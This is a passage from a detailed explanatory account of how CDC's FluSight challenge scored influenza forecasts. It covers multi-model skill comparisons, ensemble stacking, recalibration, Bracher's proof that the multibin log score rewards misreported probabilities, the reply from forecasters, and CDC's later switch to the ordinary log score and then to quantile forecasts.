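A single flu season is a small test because it has only one national peak, so Reich and colleagues compared 22 models from five institutions over the seven seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. Each model produced 233 weekly sets of forecasts, covering the seven targets for the country and all ten regions. The team scored the forecasts with a half-point margin for percentages and a one-week margin for timing, and compared them with a historical baseline that gave the same forecast every week of the season.

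The teams produced most of these forecasts after the seasons were over. They had to fit their models only to data from before each forecast date, and the organisers discouraged them from adjusting a model once they had submitted it. For seasons from 2014–15 onwards, they could retrieve the figures as first published from an archive. For earlier seasons, they had to do their best to avoid data not yet available at the time. The forecasters also knew how the seasons had gone when they designed their models, so the models may have scored somewhat better than they would have in live forecasting.

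For short-term targets, skill again fell quickly as forecasts reached further ahead. The best model, from Columbia University, had a skill of 0.55 at one week, 0.44 at two, 0.36 at three and 0.31 at four. Fifteen of the 22 models beat the historical baseline in at least six of the seven seasons when forecasting one week ahead, but seven did when forecasting four weeks ahead. Skill also varied between regions. Among models that beat the baseline on average, short-term skill was 0.54 in Region 1 (New England) and 0.24 in Region 6 (Texas and its neighbours). The baseline's skill was 0.37 in Region 1 and 0.12 in Region 6, so most of the difference came from how regular the regions' seasons were.

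The seasonal targets gave these results:

| Target | Average skill | Best model | Historical baseline | Models (of 22) above the baseline in at least six seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset week | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 8 |
| Peak week | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 15 |
| Peak intensity | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 12 |

Across all targets, 16 of the 22 models had a higher average skill than the baseline, which scored 0.20. The best model, a weighted combination of models from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, scored 0.37. These counts slightly understate how well real forecasting models did, because three of the 22 were reference models that ignored the current season, including the baseline itself, and several others were parts of the Delphi combination that the group had never meant to use alone.

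No method was clearly better. Reich and colleagues compared the three best statistical models with the three best models that simulate how flu spreads through a population, and the gap in skill was at most 0.06 on any target. The best model overall didn't win every year, and ten models had at least one season in which they beat its seven-season average. Seven seasons are a small sample even with data from several regions, because the regions tend to have good and bad flu years together.

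The half-point window protects a team from small changes in the outcome, but not from starting with a badly wrong figure. In the same study, when the first published figure was 2.5 to 3.5 points too low, the skill of four leading models averaged 0.29 lower than in weeks when the first figure was within half a point of the final one. When it was 1.5 to 2.5 points too high, their skill averaged 0.24 lower.

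### Why the onset and peak weeks were hard

Before the peak, a team has to forecast when flu activity will peak, and the data so far may fit many dates. In the seven-season comparison, only three models gave an average probability of 30% or more to the three weeks around the true peak when forecasting one week before it. In the peak week, 14 did. In 2015–16, no model's week 6 forecast gave week 10 more than a 50% chance of being the national peak. By week 10, about a third of the models did.

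Unusual seasons make this worse, because most models base their timing on earlier years. The 2015–16 season began and peaked late, so a team that expected a peak in January or February was wrong about the same event week after week. The median skill of 0.03 for the national peak week therefore comes from 25 rounds of forecasts of a single outcome.

A small revision can also move the onset week by several weeks when activity hovers near the baseline. Reich and colleagues describe an example from Region 2 in 2015–16. Figures published early in 2016 put the onset in week 2. Revisions around week 12 moved it back to week 51, and another in week 21 moved it forward to week 4, where it stayed. A team that relied on the early figures to put all its probability on week 2 scored −10, because the window around week 4 began at week 3. CDC stopped scoring onset forecasts for the region at week 10, so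 later corrections couldn't help. The median skill there was 0.003, the lowest for any region that season.

CDC's choice of which weeks to score also affected these results. It counted onset forecasts until six weeks after the onset. Since an onset takes three weeks to confirm, the last five scored forecasts normally came after the data had shown it. Those five were among 12 scored forecasts for a region where the season began in week 47, and among 24 where it began in week 7. In 2015–16 the three regions with an onset before the new year had median skills between 0.26 and 0.46, and none of the other seven exceeded 0.09. McGowan and colleagues attributed the difference to late seasons being unusual, but in late seasons a larger share of the scored forecasts also came before the data showed the onset.

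Skill scores for peak forecasts also depend on how many of the scored forecasts come after CDC has published the figure for the peak week. CDC scored peak forecasts from the start of the challenge until about a week after activity had fallen below the baseline for good. In 2015–16, only five of the 25 scored national forecasts came after the peak week's figure was published, compared with 14 of 26 the season before. If a model always put 10% probability on the weeks counted as correct before that figure was out, and 90% afterwards, its skill would be 0.33 with the timing of 2014–15 and 0.16 with that of 2015–16, although it forecast equally well in both.

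## How teams fitted their models to the score

Teams knew the scoring rule before the season began, so they could tune their models to it. This can be harmless. A team may improve its flu predictions, for instance by allowing for late reports, or widen its forecasts because its model has been too confident in the past. But it may also hedge by submitting probabilities it doesn't believe.

A model's multibin score can rise because its predictions improved, because its confidence was better judged, or because the team hedged. The ordinary log score helps to separate these causes. It is strictly proper, so hedging lowers it on average, while better predictions and better-judged confidence raise it. If a change raises the multibin score but lowers the ordinary log score on seasons the team didn't use for tuning, the change probably works like hedging, even if nobody meant to misreport.

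### Stacking in the FluSight Network

In March 2017, outside researchers who had worked with CDC on flu forecasts formed a group called the FluSight Network, in which four teams combined their models and gave more weight to those that improved the combination. The method is called stacking. It starts from the forecasts that each model would have made in past seasons. The combined probability for a bin is

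f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where f₁ to fₙ are the models' probabilities and the weights add up to 1. Stacking looks for the weights that would have scored best in the past.

Suppose that in two past weeks model A gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 to the values that counted as correct, and model B gave 0.2 and 0.4. A alone has a skill of 0.24, and B alone has a skill of 0.28. A mixture of 42% A and 58% B has a skill of 0.32, higher than either, because each model did better in the week when the other did worse.

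The network found its weights with the EM algorithm, which improves them step by step. In the example, it might start with half the weight on each model. The mixture then gives the first outcome a probability of 0.4, three-quarters of it from A, and the second a probability of 0.25, a fifth of it from A. A's new weight is the average of those two shares, 47.5%. Repeating these steps lowers the weight until it settles at about 42%.

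According to Reich and colleagues, the network chose its weights to maximize the multibin log score, although the teams had tuned most of the 21 component models to the ordinary log score. In September 2017, before running any tests, the network fixed five weighting schemes and a rule for choosing between them. It then left out one season at a time, fitted the weights to the other six, and scored the ensemble on the missing season. A single set of 21 weights gave a skill of 0.400. Separate sets for short-term and seasonal targets, 42 weights in all, gave 0.406, the best result. Separate weights for every target and region, 1,617 in all, gave 0.400 again, probably because seven seasons are too few to estimate so many weights.

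The chosen ensemble relied on eight models for short-term targets and six for seasonal ones. A model's weight did not reliably reflect its quality. Delphi-Stat, the best individual component, got no weight because it already combined other models in the set.

The network then submitted forecasts throughout 2017–18 without changing the weights. Its ensemble had a skill of 0.337, higher than any component's, and came second of the 29 models in the challenge, behind a system that pooled people's judgements. CDC's equal-weight average of the other 28 scored 0.321. The ensemble also beat an equal-weight average of the network's own models, which is a better test of the weights because more than two-thirds of the models in CDC's average were not in the network. Because of this result, CDC used the network's ensemble in its reports the following season.

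### How the Delphi group trained its ensemble

*Pancasting* (Brooks, 2020), a doctoral thesis, describes how the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University built Delphi-Stat, which combined ten forecasting methods in 2015–16. The group also found the methods' weights by stacking, but it trained them on the ordinary log score, even though CDC ranked teams by the multibin score. One reason Brooks gives is that the ordinary score is proper.

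The ensemble that Brooks tested most fully changed its weights during the season. The group set each week's weights using past forecasts made within four weeks of the same date, so a method that did well in autumn could get more weight then. Over six seasons, this ensemble averaged −2.53 on the ordinary log score, compared with −2.65 for the best single method and −2.72 for an equal-weight average.

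Most of the Delphi ensemble's advantage over the best single method came from avoiding probabilities near zero. Every individual method except the uniform forecast, which gives all bins the same probability, sometimes gave the actual outcome a probability below e⁻¹⁰. Delphi therefore mixed some of the uniform forecast into the ensemble. It chose the amount using the rule of three, under which an event that has not occurred in n trials could still plausibly have a probability of up to 3/n. With 11 past seasons in 11 locations, n is 121, so Delphi gave the uniform forecast a weight of 3/121, or about 2.5%. Spread over 131 bins, this gives each bin a probability of at least 0.00019 and keeps the ordinary log score above about −8.6.

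A team can mix in the uniform forecast and still report honestly. A model may give no probability to a peak of 8% simply because none of its simulated seasons reached that level. The team doesn't believe such a peak is impossible, so the extra 2.5% brings the report closer to what the team believes. A team trying to exploit CDC's floor at −10 would instead have cut its smallest probabilities to zero.

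Delphi trained a second set of weights for point predictions, the single values that teams submitted alongside their probabilities. CDC asked teams to choose these values to minimize absolute error, which makes the median the best value to report. Delphi therefore fitted these weights to absolute error and left out the uniform forecast. Because Delphi fitted the two sets of weights separately, its point prediction could differ from the median of its distribution even if it wasn't trying to misreport.

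Brooks lists the steps from simulated seasons to final probabilities, and none of them sharpens forecasts to suit the multibin score. In later versions, the group smoothed each method's probabilities over neighbouring values, which would blur the spikes and gaps typical of a forecast hedged for that score. Delphi-Stat still came first in 2015–16 and second in 2016–17, before dropping to eighth in 2017–18. A team could evidently do well under the multibin score without hedging, though hedging might have raised its score further.

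### Correcting over- and underconfidence

Suppose a model has given many events a probability of 80%, and 60% of them have happened. A team that knows this record no longer has reason to believe the model's 80% forecasts. Reporting 60% instead is more honest and also raises the team's expected log score.

Making such changes systematically is called recalibration. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021) tested it on 27 FluSight forecasters over nine seasons in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*. They first calculated the share of each forecast's probability that lay below the actual outcome. If a forecaster is well calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 0.5 if its forecasts are too wide, and near 0 and 1 if they are too narrow.

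The correction multiplies the forecast's probability at each position by how often outcomes have fallen there, relative to an even spread:

f*(y) = g(F(y)) × f(y).

Here f is the original forecast, F(y) is the share of its probability below y, and g is the density of the positions of past outcomes. If 70% of outcomes have fallen in the middle half of a model's forecasts, the method multiplies the probabilities there by 1.4 and those outside by 0.6. If the pattern continues, the log score rises on average by 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.08. Rumack and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected gain is the average of ln g over the positions where outcomes fall. This gain is never negative and is zero only if the forecaster was already calibrated.

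Estimating g from only a few past seasons is difficult. Rumack and colleagues used one estimate that follows the past positions closely and another that fits a smooth two-parameter curve, the beta distribution. They corrected the forecast with each estimate, then averaged the two corrected forecasts with the uncorrected one, using the weights that did best on other seasons. They based each correction only on forecasts made within three weeks of the same date. Some models change too slowly, so their forecasts are too low before the peak and too high after it. If the correction combined both periods, these errors could cancel out and go uncorrected.

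Rumack and colleagues corrected forecasts using where past outcomes had fallen in each forecaster's predicted distributions. This improved the short-term log scores of almost all 27 forecasters and the seasonal log scores of about three-quarters. Once the peak has clearly passed, a forecast gives nearly all its probability to the right bin, so the outcome's position in the distribution comes out at about 0.5. A run of such positions looks like underconfidence. If the correction uses them to adjust forecasts made before the peak is clear, it makes those forecasts too confident. The team would then submit worse probabilities by mistake, with no strategic motive.

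Ensembles need recalibration even if their member models are well calibrated. Suppose two models each forecast with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, one centred on 2.0% and the other on 2.8%. The average of the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, because it includes the disagreement between the models as well as the uncertainty in each. Consistent with this, Rumack and colleagues got better results when they combined the models before recalibrating than when they recalibrated first. Recalibration improved the ensemble by about as much as waiting two more days for data would have.

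In *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza*, Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues (2022) used a beta-transformed ensemble, which takes a weighted average of the models' forecasts and passes its cumulative probabilities through a beta curve. They fitted the curve's two parameters together with the weights. When both parameters are 1, the average doesn't change. When both are 2, the forecast narrows, so the range that held the middle 50% of the probability holds 69%, and the range that held the lowest 10% holds 2.8%. Unequal parameters can also shift the forecast up or down.

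The beta-transformed ensemble was fitted to the ordinary log score and tested on the short-term targets of 2016–17 to 2018–19, using only earlier seasons for training. Its average score was −3.03, compared with −3.06 for an ordinary weighted average. A more flexible version, which mixes two beta curves and has twice as many parameters, scored −3.02. The two versions typically gave the actual outcome a probability 3% and 4% higher, in relative terms, than the weighted average did.

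The transformed ensembles scored better on average but were not well calibrated throughout. Wattanachit and colleagues found that they corrected the forecasts' excess width but tended to predict too little flu, especially three or four weeks ahead. They suggest that health officials who most want to avoid missing a severe season might prefer the wider forecasts, despite their lower scores.

### Hedging that nobody intended

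Narrowing a forecast that is too wide improves both the ordinary and the multibin log score, but the multibin score keeps improving after the forecast becomes too narrow. Suppose a model's predicted peak week has been exactly right in 40% of past cases, one week early or late in 20% each, and two weeks early or late in 10% each. The team has to choose how widely the model spreads its probability around the predicted week.

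| Setting | Two weeks early | One week early | Predicted week | One week late | Two weeks late | Average ordinary log score | Average multibin log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 15% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 15% | −1.50 | −0.52 |
| Matches past errors | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | −1.47 | −0.47 |
| Narrow | 5% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% | −1.52 | −0.43 |
| Very narrow | 1% | 9% | 80% | 9% | 1% | −1.97 | −0.51 |

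A team using the ordinary log score would choose the setting that matches past errors, while a team using the multibin score would choose the narrow setting, which assigns a 10% probability to errors of two weeks even though they occur 20% of the time. The second team might sincerely think it had corrected an underconfident model.

Cross-validation, in which a team tests each setting on seasons left out of the fitting, doesn't stop teams from choosing the narrow setting. It helps them avoid settings that happen to suit a few past seasons, but the narrow setting does score better on new seasons. With more data, teams would choose it more reliably.

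Brooks reports a case in which two versions of a real model ranked differently under the two scores. Delphi tested several methods with and without a preliminary step that estimated how the latest figures would be revised and what the next one would be. One method, called empirical Bayes, used only the average of these estimates and treated it as certain. Adding the step raised its multibin score from −2.00 to −1.85 but lowered its ordinary log score from −4.65 to −5.13, so a team's decision to adopt the step would have depended on which score it used to select models. The better central estimates may have helped under the multibin score, which penalised false certainty only slightly when figures were a few tenths of a point off.

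Bracher strongly doubts that FluSight teams consciously gamed the multibin score, but says that tuning by cross-validation could have led them to hedge without knowing it. The clearest documented opportunity for this was the FluSight Network's choice of weights. Reich and colleagues state that the network did not modify its forecasts to exploit the score, but choosing weights to maximize the multibin score can still favour models whose forecasts are too narrow.

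The effect was probably small. The network could only reweight existing forecasts, most of which the teams had tuned to the ordinary log score, and averaging tends to widen forecasts. In the seven training seasons the ensemble's forecasts were often too wide, the opposite of what strong hedging would produce. In 2017–18 its short-term forecasts were well calibrated. Its peak forecasts were somewhat too narrow, but the severity of that season could explain this without hedging. Training a second set of weights on the ordinary log score would measure the effect directly, but Reich and colleagues' main results don't include that comparison.

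More than two-thirds of the models in the 2017–18 challenge were outside the network, so its statement doesn't cover them, and there is no comparable account of how most of their makers chose settings. The submitted forecasts alone can't show whether a team hedged, because a forecast that is too narrow as a result of hedging can look just like one from a model that is simply overconfident. Gaps between bins would be more suspicious, but a model that runs too few simulations and doesn't smooth the results can also leave gaps.

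## 2019: the proof that the multibin score rewards misreporting, and the reply

In September 2019 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published two short letters about the multibin score. In the first, Johannes Bracher of the University of Zurich showed that a team could raise its expected score by submitting probabilities it didn't believe. Eight flu forecasters replied, two of them from CDC.

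Forecasters already knew that the score was improper, and the seven-season comparison of 22 models had mentioned it earlier that year. Bracher added a way to calculate which false report has the highest expected score and how much a team can gain by submitting it. The problem also extended beyond FluSight, since at least a dozen scientific papers had used the score by then, including one on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

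### The score of a blurred forecast

Let qᵢ be the probability that a forecaster reports for week i. For the peak week, the multibin score adds up the probabilities for the correct week and the weeks just before and after it. Bracher rewrites this sum as an average. He replaces the probability for each week with the average for that week and its two neighbours:

bᵢ = (qᵢ₋₁ + qᵢ + qᵢ₊₁)/3.

The result, b, is a blurred version of the report. If the forecaster gives 100% to week 4, for example, the blurred version gives one third each to weeks 3, 4 and 5. Her multibin score is then

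ln(qᵢ₋₁ + qᵢ + qᵢ₊₁) = ln(3bᵢ) = ln bᵢ + ln 3.

If d bins count on each side of the correct one, each blurred probability is an average over 2d + 1 bins, and the last term is ln(2d + 1). For the percentage targets, d was 5, so this term is ln 11, or about 2.40.

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so only ln bᵢ, the ordinary log score of the blurred report, matters to her. Because the ordinary log score is strictly proper, its expected value is highest when b equals her belief. She should therefore submit a report that becomes her belief when blurred. If she submits the belief itself, blurring makes it too wide.

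Blurring a report adds d(d + 1)/3 to its variance, which is 2/3 for weeks and 10 for tenth-point bins. If the blurred report exactly matches the forecaster's belief, the original report's variance must therefore be smaller than the belief's by that amount.

When such a report exists, she can find it one week at a time. Suppose she believes the peak has a probability of 1/12 in week 2, 1/4 in week 3, 1/3 in week 4, 1/4 in week 5 and 1/12 in week 6. She reports nothing for weeks 1 and 2, so the blurred probability for week 2 is a third of what she reports for week 3, and she reports 1/4 there to make it 1/12. For the blurred probability in week 3 to be 1/4, her reported probabilities for weeks 2, 3 and 4 must add up to 3/4, which leaves 1/2 for week 4. The same step gives 1/4 for week 5 and nothing for week 6.

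Often no exact solution exists. A blurred report can't give more than a third to any single week, so it can't match the belief of a forecaster who is 60% sure of one. She then has to search numerically for the report whose blurred version comes closest to her belief p, in the sense of making

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ)

as small as possible. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected log score that a forecaster loses by reporting b when she believes p.

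Bracher assumes that the forecaster's belief gives no probability to the first d and last d bins, so that blurring doesn't move any probability beyond the first or last bin. Adding empty bins at both ends always satisfies this assumption.

### Four beliefs and their best reports

Bracher works through four beliefs about the peak week:

| Belief | Best report | Expected score of the belief | Expected score of the best report |
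|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3 to 5: one third each | Week 4: 100% | −0.270 | 0 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | Weeks 3 to 5: 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Weeks 3 and 5: 1/2 each | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | Week 3: about 91%; week 5: about 9% | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the first case the forecaster takes no risk by claiming to be certain. If she reports one third for each of weeks 3, 4 and 5, she scores −0.405 when the peak comes in week 3, because the probabilities for weeks 2, 3 and 4 add up to 2/3. She scores the same if it comes in week 5, and 0 if it comes in week 4. If she reports 100% for week 4, she scores 0 in all three cases. Under the linear score, a forecaster who exaggerates does worse when her favourite week is wrong, but here she can't do worse in any outcome she thinks possible.

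The second forecaster gains less, and her best report still peaks in the right place. But it gives zero probability to weeks 2 and 6, which she thinks have a combined probability of one in six.

The third belief differs from the second only in giving more weight to weeks 2 and 6, yet its best report has two peaks. The forecaster thinks week 4 is the most likely week and reports zero for it. These are the probabilities that count towards her score:

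| If the season peaks in week | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Probability counted if she reports her belief | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability counted if she reports weeks 3 and 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

She loses a little if the peak comes in week 3 or 5, the two weeks she named, and gains if it comes in any other week. If it comes in week 4, she gets a perfect score even though her forecast ruled that week out.

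In the fourth case, the best report changes which week appears most likely. The forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance of being the peak and thinks week 1 is impossible. Probability placed on week 2 counts if the peak comes in week 1, 2 or 3. Probability placed on week 3 counts if it comes in week 2, 3 or 4, which she thinks is 92.5% likely. She therefore reports 91% for week 3, which she gives a 20% chance, and nothing for week 2. A hospital that planned its staffing around this forecast would expect the peak a week later than she does.

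### When hedging pays most

A forecaster who has narrowed the peak to two adjacent weeks gains nothing by misreporting. If she is sure it will come in week 5 or week 6, her honest forecast scores 0, the highest possible score, because the probabilities she gives to both weeks count whichever one is correct. Any other split between the two weeks also scores 0, even 100% on one of them, so she has no incentive to report the split accurately.

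She also gains little if she is very uncertain. Her maximum gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her belief and its blurred version, and blurring hardly changes a smooth distribution much wider than the scoring window. For a bell-shaped belief about the ILINet percentage, this maximum is about 0.005 if the standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points and about 0.055 if it is 0.4 points. Teams therefore gain most from hedging when their uncertainty is similar in size to the margin that CDC allows, as it often is for forecasts a week or two ahead.

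For percentages, the best reports can look even stranger than those for the peak week. Suppose a forecaster thinks that next week's value is equally likely to fall in any of the 22 tenth-point bins from 2.0% to 4.1%. She gets the highest expected score by putting 50% on the 2.5% bin, 50% on the 3.6% bin and nothing on the others, even though she thinks they are just as likely. Any outcome from 2.0% to 3.0% is within five bins of the first, and any outcome from 3.1% to 4.1% is within five bins of the second, so she scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, wherever in the range the value falls. An honest report also scores −0.69 in the middle of the range but scores less towards the ends, and averages −0.85.

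### The Los Alamos forecasts of 2016–17

Real forecasts are less tidy than these examples, so Bracher tested the strategy on national forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17. The team's statistical method had done very well over several years. The team's paper *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) had noted that a forecast could get a perfect score of 0 by putting all its probability on the correct bin or those next to it.

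Bracher treated each submitted forecast as the team's true belief and calculated the report with the best expected multibin score. He then scored both versions against what happened, using only the parts of the season that the seven-season comparison had counted. The optimised forecasts had a better average on all seven targets:

| Target | Average score as submitted | Average score optimised | Skill as submitted | Skill optimised |
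|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Onset week | −0.39 | −0.33 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Peak intensity | −0.62 | −0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The average gain over the seven targets is 0.06, which raises skill by about 6%. In *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, Osthus (2022) calculated, for another purpose, how far each model would have fallen in the national and regional challenges from 2016–17 to 2018–19 if its overall skill had been 6% lower. The average drop was just over one place, but for models in the top ten it was almost three. Osthus calculated the effect of lower skill, not higher, and Bracher's figures cover only national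 forecasts. Still, a gain of this size could plausibly have decided who won.

The optimised forecasts looked odd. Los Alamos's onset forecasts from weeks 49 and 50 of 2016 each had a single peak, but the optimised versions had several, and in week 49 the most likely onset week shifted by one week. The optimised forecasts from February 2017 for the ILINet percentage one week ahead consisted of separate spikes with empty bins between them. Bracher doubted that such forecasts would be useful to public health experts.

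The proof that hedging can raise a team's expected score does not depend on what happened in 2016–17. The test gives a rough size for the gain, but only for one team in one season. Three of the seven targets (onset week, peak week and peak intensity) had only one national outcome each, so the improvement on each is close to a single observation repeated over many weekly forecasts.

The calculation also assumes that Los Alamos believed exactly what it submitted. If its forecasts were wider than its past errors justified, narrowing them would have improved the scores even without hedging, so part of the gain might have come from correcting underconfidence. But the improvement suggests that Los Alamos was not already exploiting the score fully. If it had been, narrowing its forecasts further would probably have worsened its scores.

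### Looking for hedging in the archive

None of this shows that any team gamed the score, and Bracher doubted that any had. The submitted forecasts are public, so anyone could check them for the spikes and gaps that his optimised versions have, but nobody appears to have published such a check. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of the archive, covers ten seasons of submitted forecasts, but it compares types of model and examines whether teams improve with experience.

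A search that found no spikes wouldn't rule out hedging, because a team can get most of the benefit from a smooth forecast. Suppose a forecaster's belief about next week's percentage is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Her expected multibin score is about −0.463 if she reports this belief, and rises to about −0.415 if she keeps the same centre but reports a standard deviation of 0.25 points. No report can do better than −0.407, so narrowing the forecast gets her more than four-fifths of the possible gain.

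This forecast would look normal on a chart, but the forecaster herself believes its 95% interval has only a 78% chance of containing the outcome.

A better test would compare the same models before and after CDC changed the rule in 2019–20. If the multibin score had led teams to narrow their forecasts, those forecasts should have become wider relative to their errors once the incentive was gone. However, only one season under the new rule can be used, because CDC stopped asking for ILINet percentages after it. COVID-19 disrupted the last weeks of that season, and teams also changed their models between seasons for other reasons.

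### The reply from forecasters and CDC

In *Reply to Bracher*, Reich, Osthus and colleagues (2019) defended the multibin score on the grounds that public health officials could interpret it. The eight forecasters were well placed to judge the practical side, since they included Matthew Biggerstaff and Michael Johansson of CDC as well as people who had competed in FluSight for years, such as Osthus of Los Alamos.

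The multibin score had the advantage of being easier to interpret than the ordinary log score. When CDC exponentiated the average multibin score, the result was the typical probability that a team had given to values close enough to the truth for practical purposes. The log score gives the typical probability of one narrow bin, which is hard to relate to any decision. For example, a bell-shaped forecast with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, centred exactly on the outcome, gives the 0.1-point bin containing the outcome a probability of only about 0.10, while the multibin score credits the same forecast with 0.83. An official who saw a skill of 0.10 could easily mistake an excellent forecast for a poor one.

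But CDC could publish an easily understood number without using it to rank teams. Bracher recommended evaluating forecasts with a proper score and reporting a simpler measure alongside it for health officials. Teams would then have had little reason to hedge, as long as they competed on the proper score.

Dishonest forecasts also make the multibin figure misleading to officials, even though it is easy to read. The forecaster who narrows her standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.25 points reports a 97% chance that the value will fall in the eleven bins around her central estimate, when she believes the chance is 83%.

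Osthus scored the 2018–19 challenges under both the multibin score and the ordinary log score, adding a new, faster model called Inferno to the models that had taken part. Models that did well under one rule tended to do well under the other. Dante, which had won both challenges under the multibin score, came first in the national and regional challenge and second in the state challenge under the log score. Inferno fell from second to fourth in one challenge and from second to third in the other.

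Similar rankings don't refute Bracher's objection, because they come from forecasts that teams had already submitted. Teams prepared those forecasts knowing that the multibin score would decide their rank, and re-ranking them doesn't show what teams would have submitted under another rule. If every leading team had narrowed its forecasts by the same amount, all of them would have lost points under the ordinary log score, but their order might not have changed.

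The comparison is evidence against some kinds of hedging. A team that submitted spikes and gaps would have scored −10 under the ordinary log score whenever the outcome fell in an empty bin, and would have quickly fallen down the ranking. Smoothly narrowing a forecast from 0.4 to 0.25 points raises the expected multibin score by about 0.05 but lowers the expected ordinary log score by 0.31, which cuts skill by more than a quarter. So if Dante's team had hedged heavily while the other teams reported honestly, Dante should have fallen much further than it did. The comparison can't detect mild hedging, or hedging that most of the leaders shared.

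Even small changes in rank matter to teams that want to win, and the state challenge would have had a different winner under the ordinary log score. Osthus, who signed the 2019 reply, concluded in 2022 that the organisers' choice of score "is of consequence", and described forecasting challenges as a powerful way to steer how people build models.

One rule rewards getting close to the right value, and the other rewards giving a high probability to the exact bin. An honest model may be better at the first than the second, so these shifts aren't evidence that Dante hedged.

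In 2021 Bracher and two of the people who had replied to him, Nicholas Reich and Evan Ray, wrote a paper on scoring epidemic forecasts with the statistician Tilmann Gneiting. They describe the multibin score as easier for practitioners to interpret but improper, accepting the main point of each letter. They also explain the weighted interval score, which is proper and credits near misses, so CDC did not have to choose between the two properties.

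### The return to the ordinary log score

CDC went back to the ordinary log score for the 2019–20 season. As late as August 2019, while CDC was still evaluating the 2018–19 forecasts, Lutz and colleagues described the multibin rule as final. Bracher's letter and the reply appeared online in late September, shortly before the new flu season. CDC may have decided before then, since two of its staff helped write the reply.

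The available explanations for the change come from forecasters. Osthus writes that the debate over proper and improper scores motivated it. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's work and the response to that work. CDC therefore seems to have accepted the criticism in practice, even though its staff had signed the letter defending the old score.

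Only the probability in the correct bin now counted. CDC kept the tenth-point bins and the floor at −10, but the large incentives to misreport were gone. The forecaster's best report under the multibin score had given half its probability to week 3 and half to week 5. She believed the season had a two in three chance of peaking in some other week, in which case that report would now score −10. Its expected score would be −6.9, compared with −1.6 for reporting what she believed.

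The switch to single-bin scoring sharply lowered published skills. A smooth, wide forecast of a percentage puts almost eleven times as much probability in the eleven-bin window as in the single bin in the middle, so a team could submit equally good forecasts in 2018–19 and 2019–20 and see its skill fall to a tenth. For onset and peak week, where three weeks had counted before, skill could fall by as much as two-thirds.

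CDC also gave up some protection against revisions, which had been one of its reasons for the window. The loss was modest for smooth forecasts. Suppose a forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and is centred 0.4 points below the published value. If CDC revises that value upwards by 0.1 points, the ordinary log score falls by 0.28, whereas the multibin score would have fallen by 0.16.

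## 2020 to 2023: scoring quantile forecasts with the weighted interval score

CDC scored only one season of ILINet forecasts with the restored log score. The next FluSight forecasts, in January 2022, used a format that forecasters had developed for COVID-19. Teams now gave 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated probability of not exceeding, instead of a probability for each bin. Quantiles alone are not enough to calculate a log score, so CDC moved to the weighted interval score (WIS), which is proper and also gives credit for near misses.

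### Why COVID-19 forecasters chose quantiles

In April 2020, CDC and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. ILINet percentages had been easy to divide into bins because forecasters had years of data and knew roughly how high the figures could go. As Bracher and colleagues explain, COVID-19 figures varied so much between places and over time that teams working under time pressure might not have been able to agree on sensible bins. A bin ten deaths wide might cover every likely outcome in a small state, while a large state could need hundreds. Flu admissions pose the same problem. In the 2022–23 season, weekly national admissions peaked at 26,600 in December and fell below 1,000 by May (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting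 in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*).

Quantiles can be used for outcomes on any scale. If a team reports 120 as its 0.75 quantile, it gives a 75% chance that the outcome will be 120 or lower. The hub asked for quantiles at 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99, and at steps of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. These make up a median and 11 central intervals, the narrowest with a 10% chance of containing the outcome and the widest with a 98% chance.

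The format is also compact, using 23 numbers per forecast instead of the 131 in an ILINet forecast. Size mattered because the hub had stored 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022 (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). The hub asked for only seven quantiles for cases, which teams could forecast for more than 3,000 counties.

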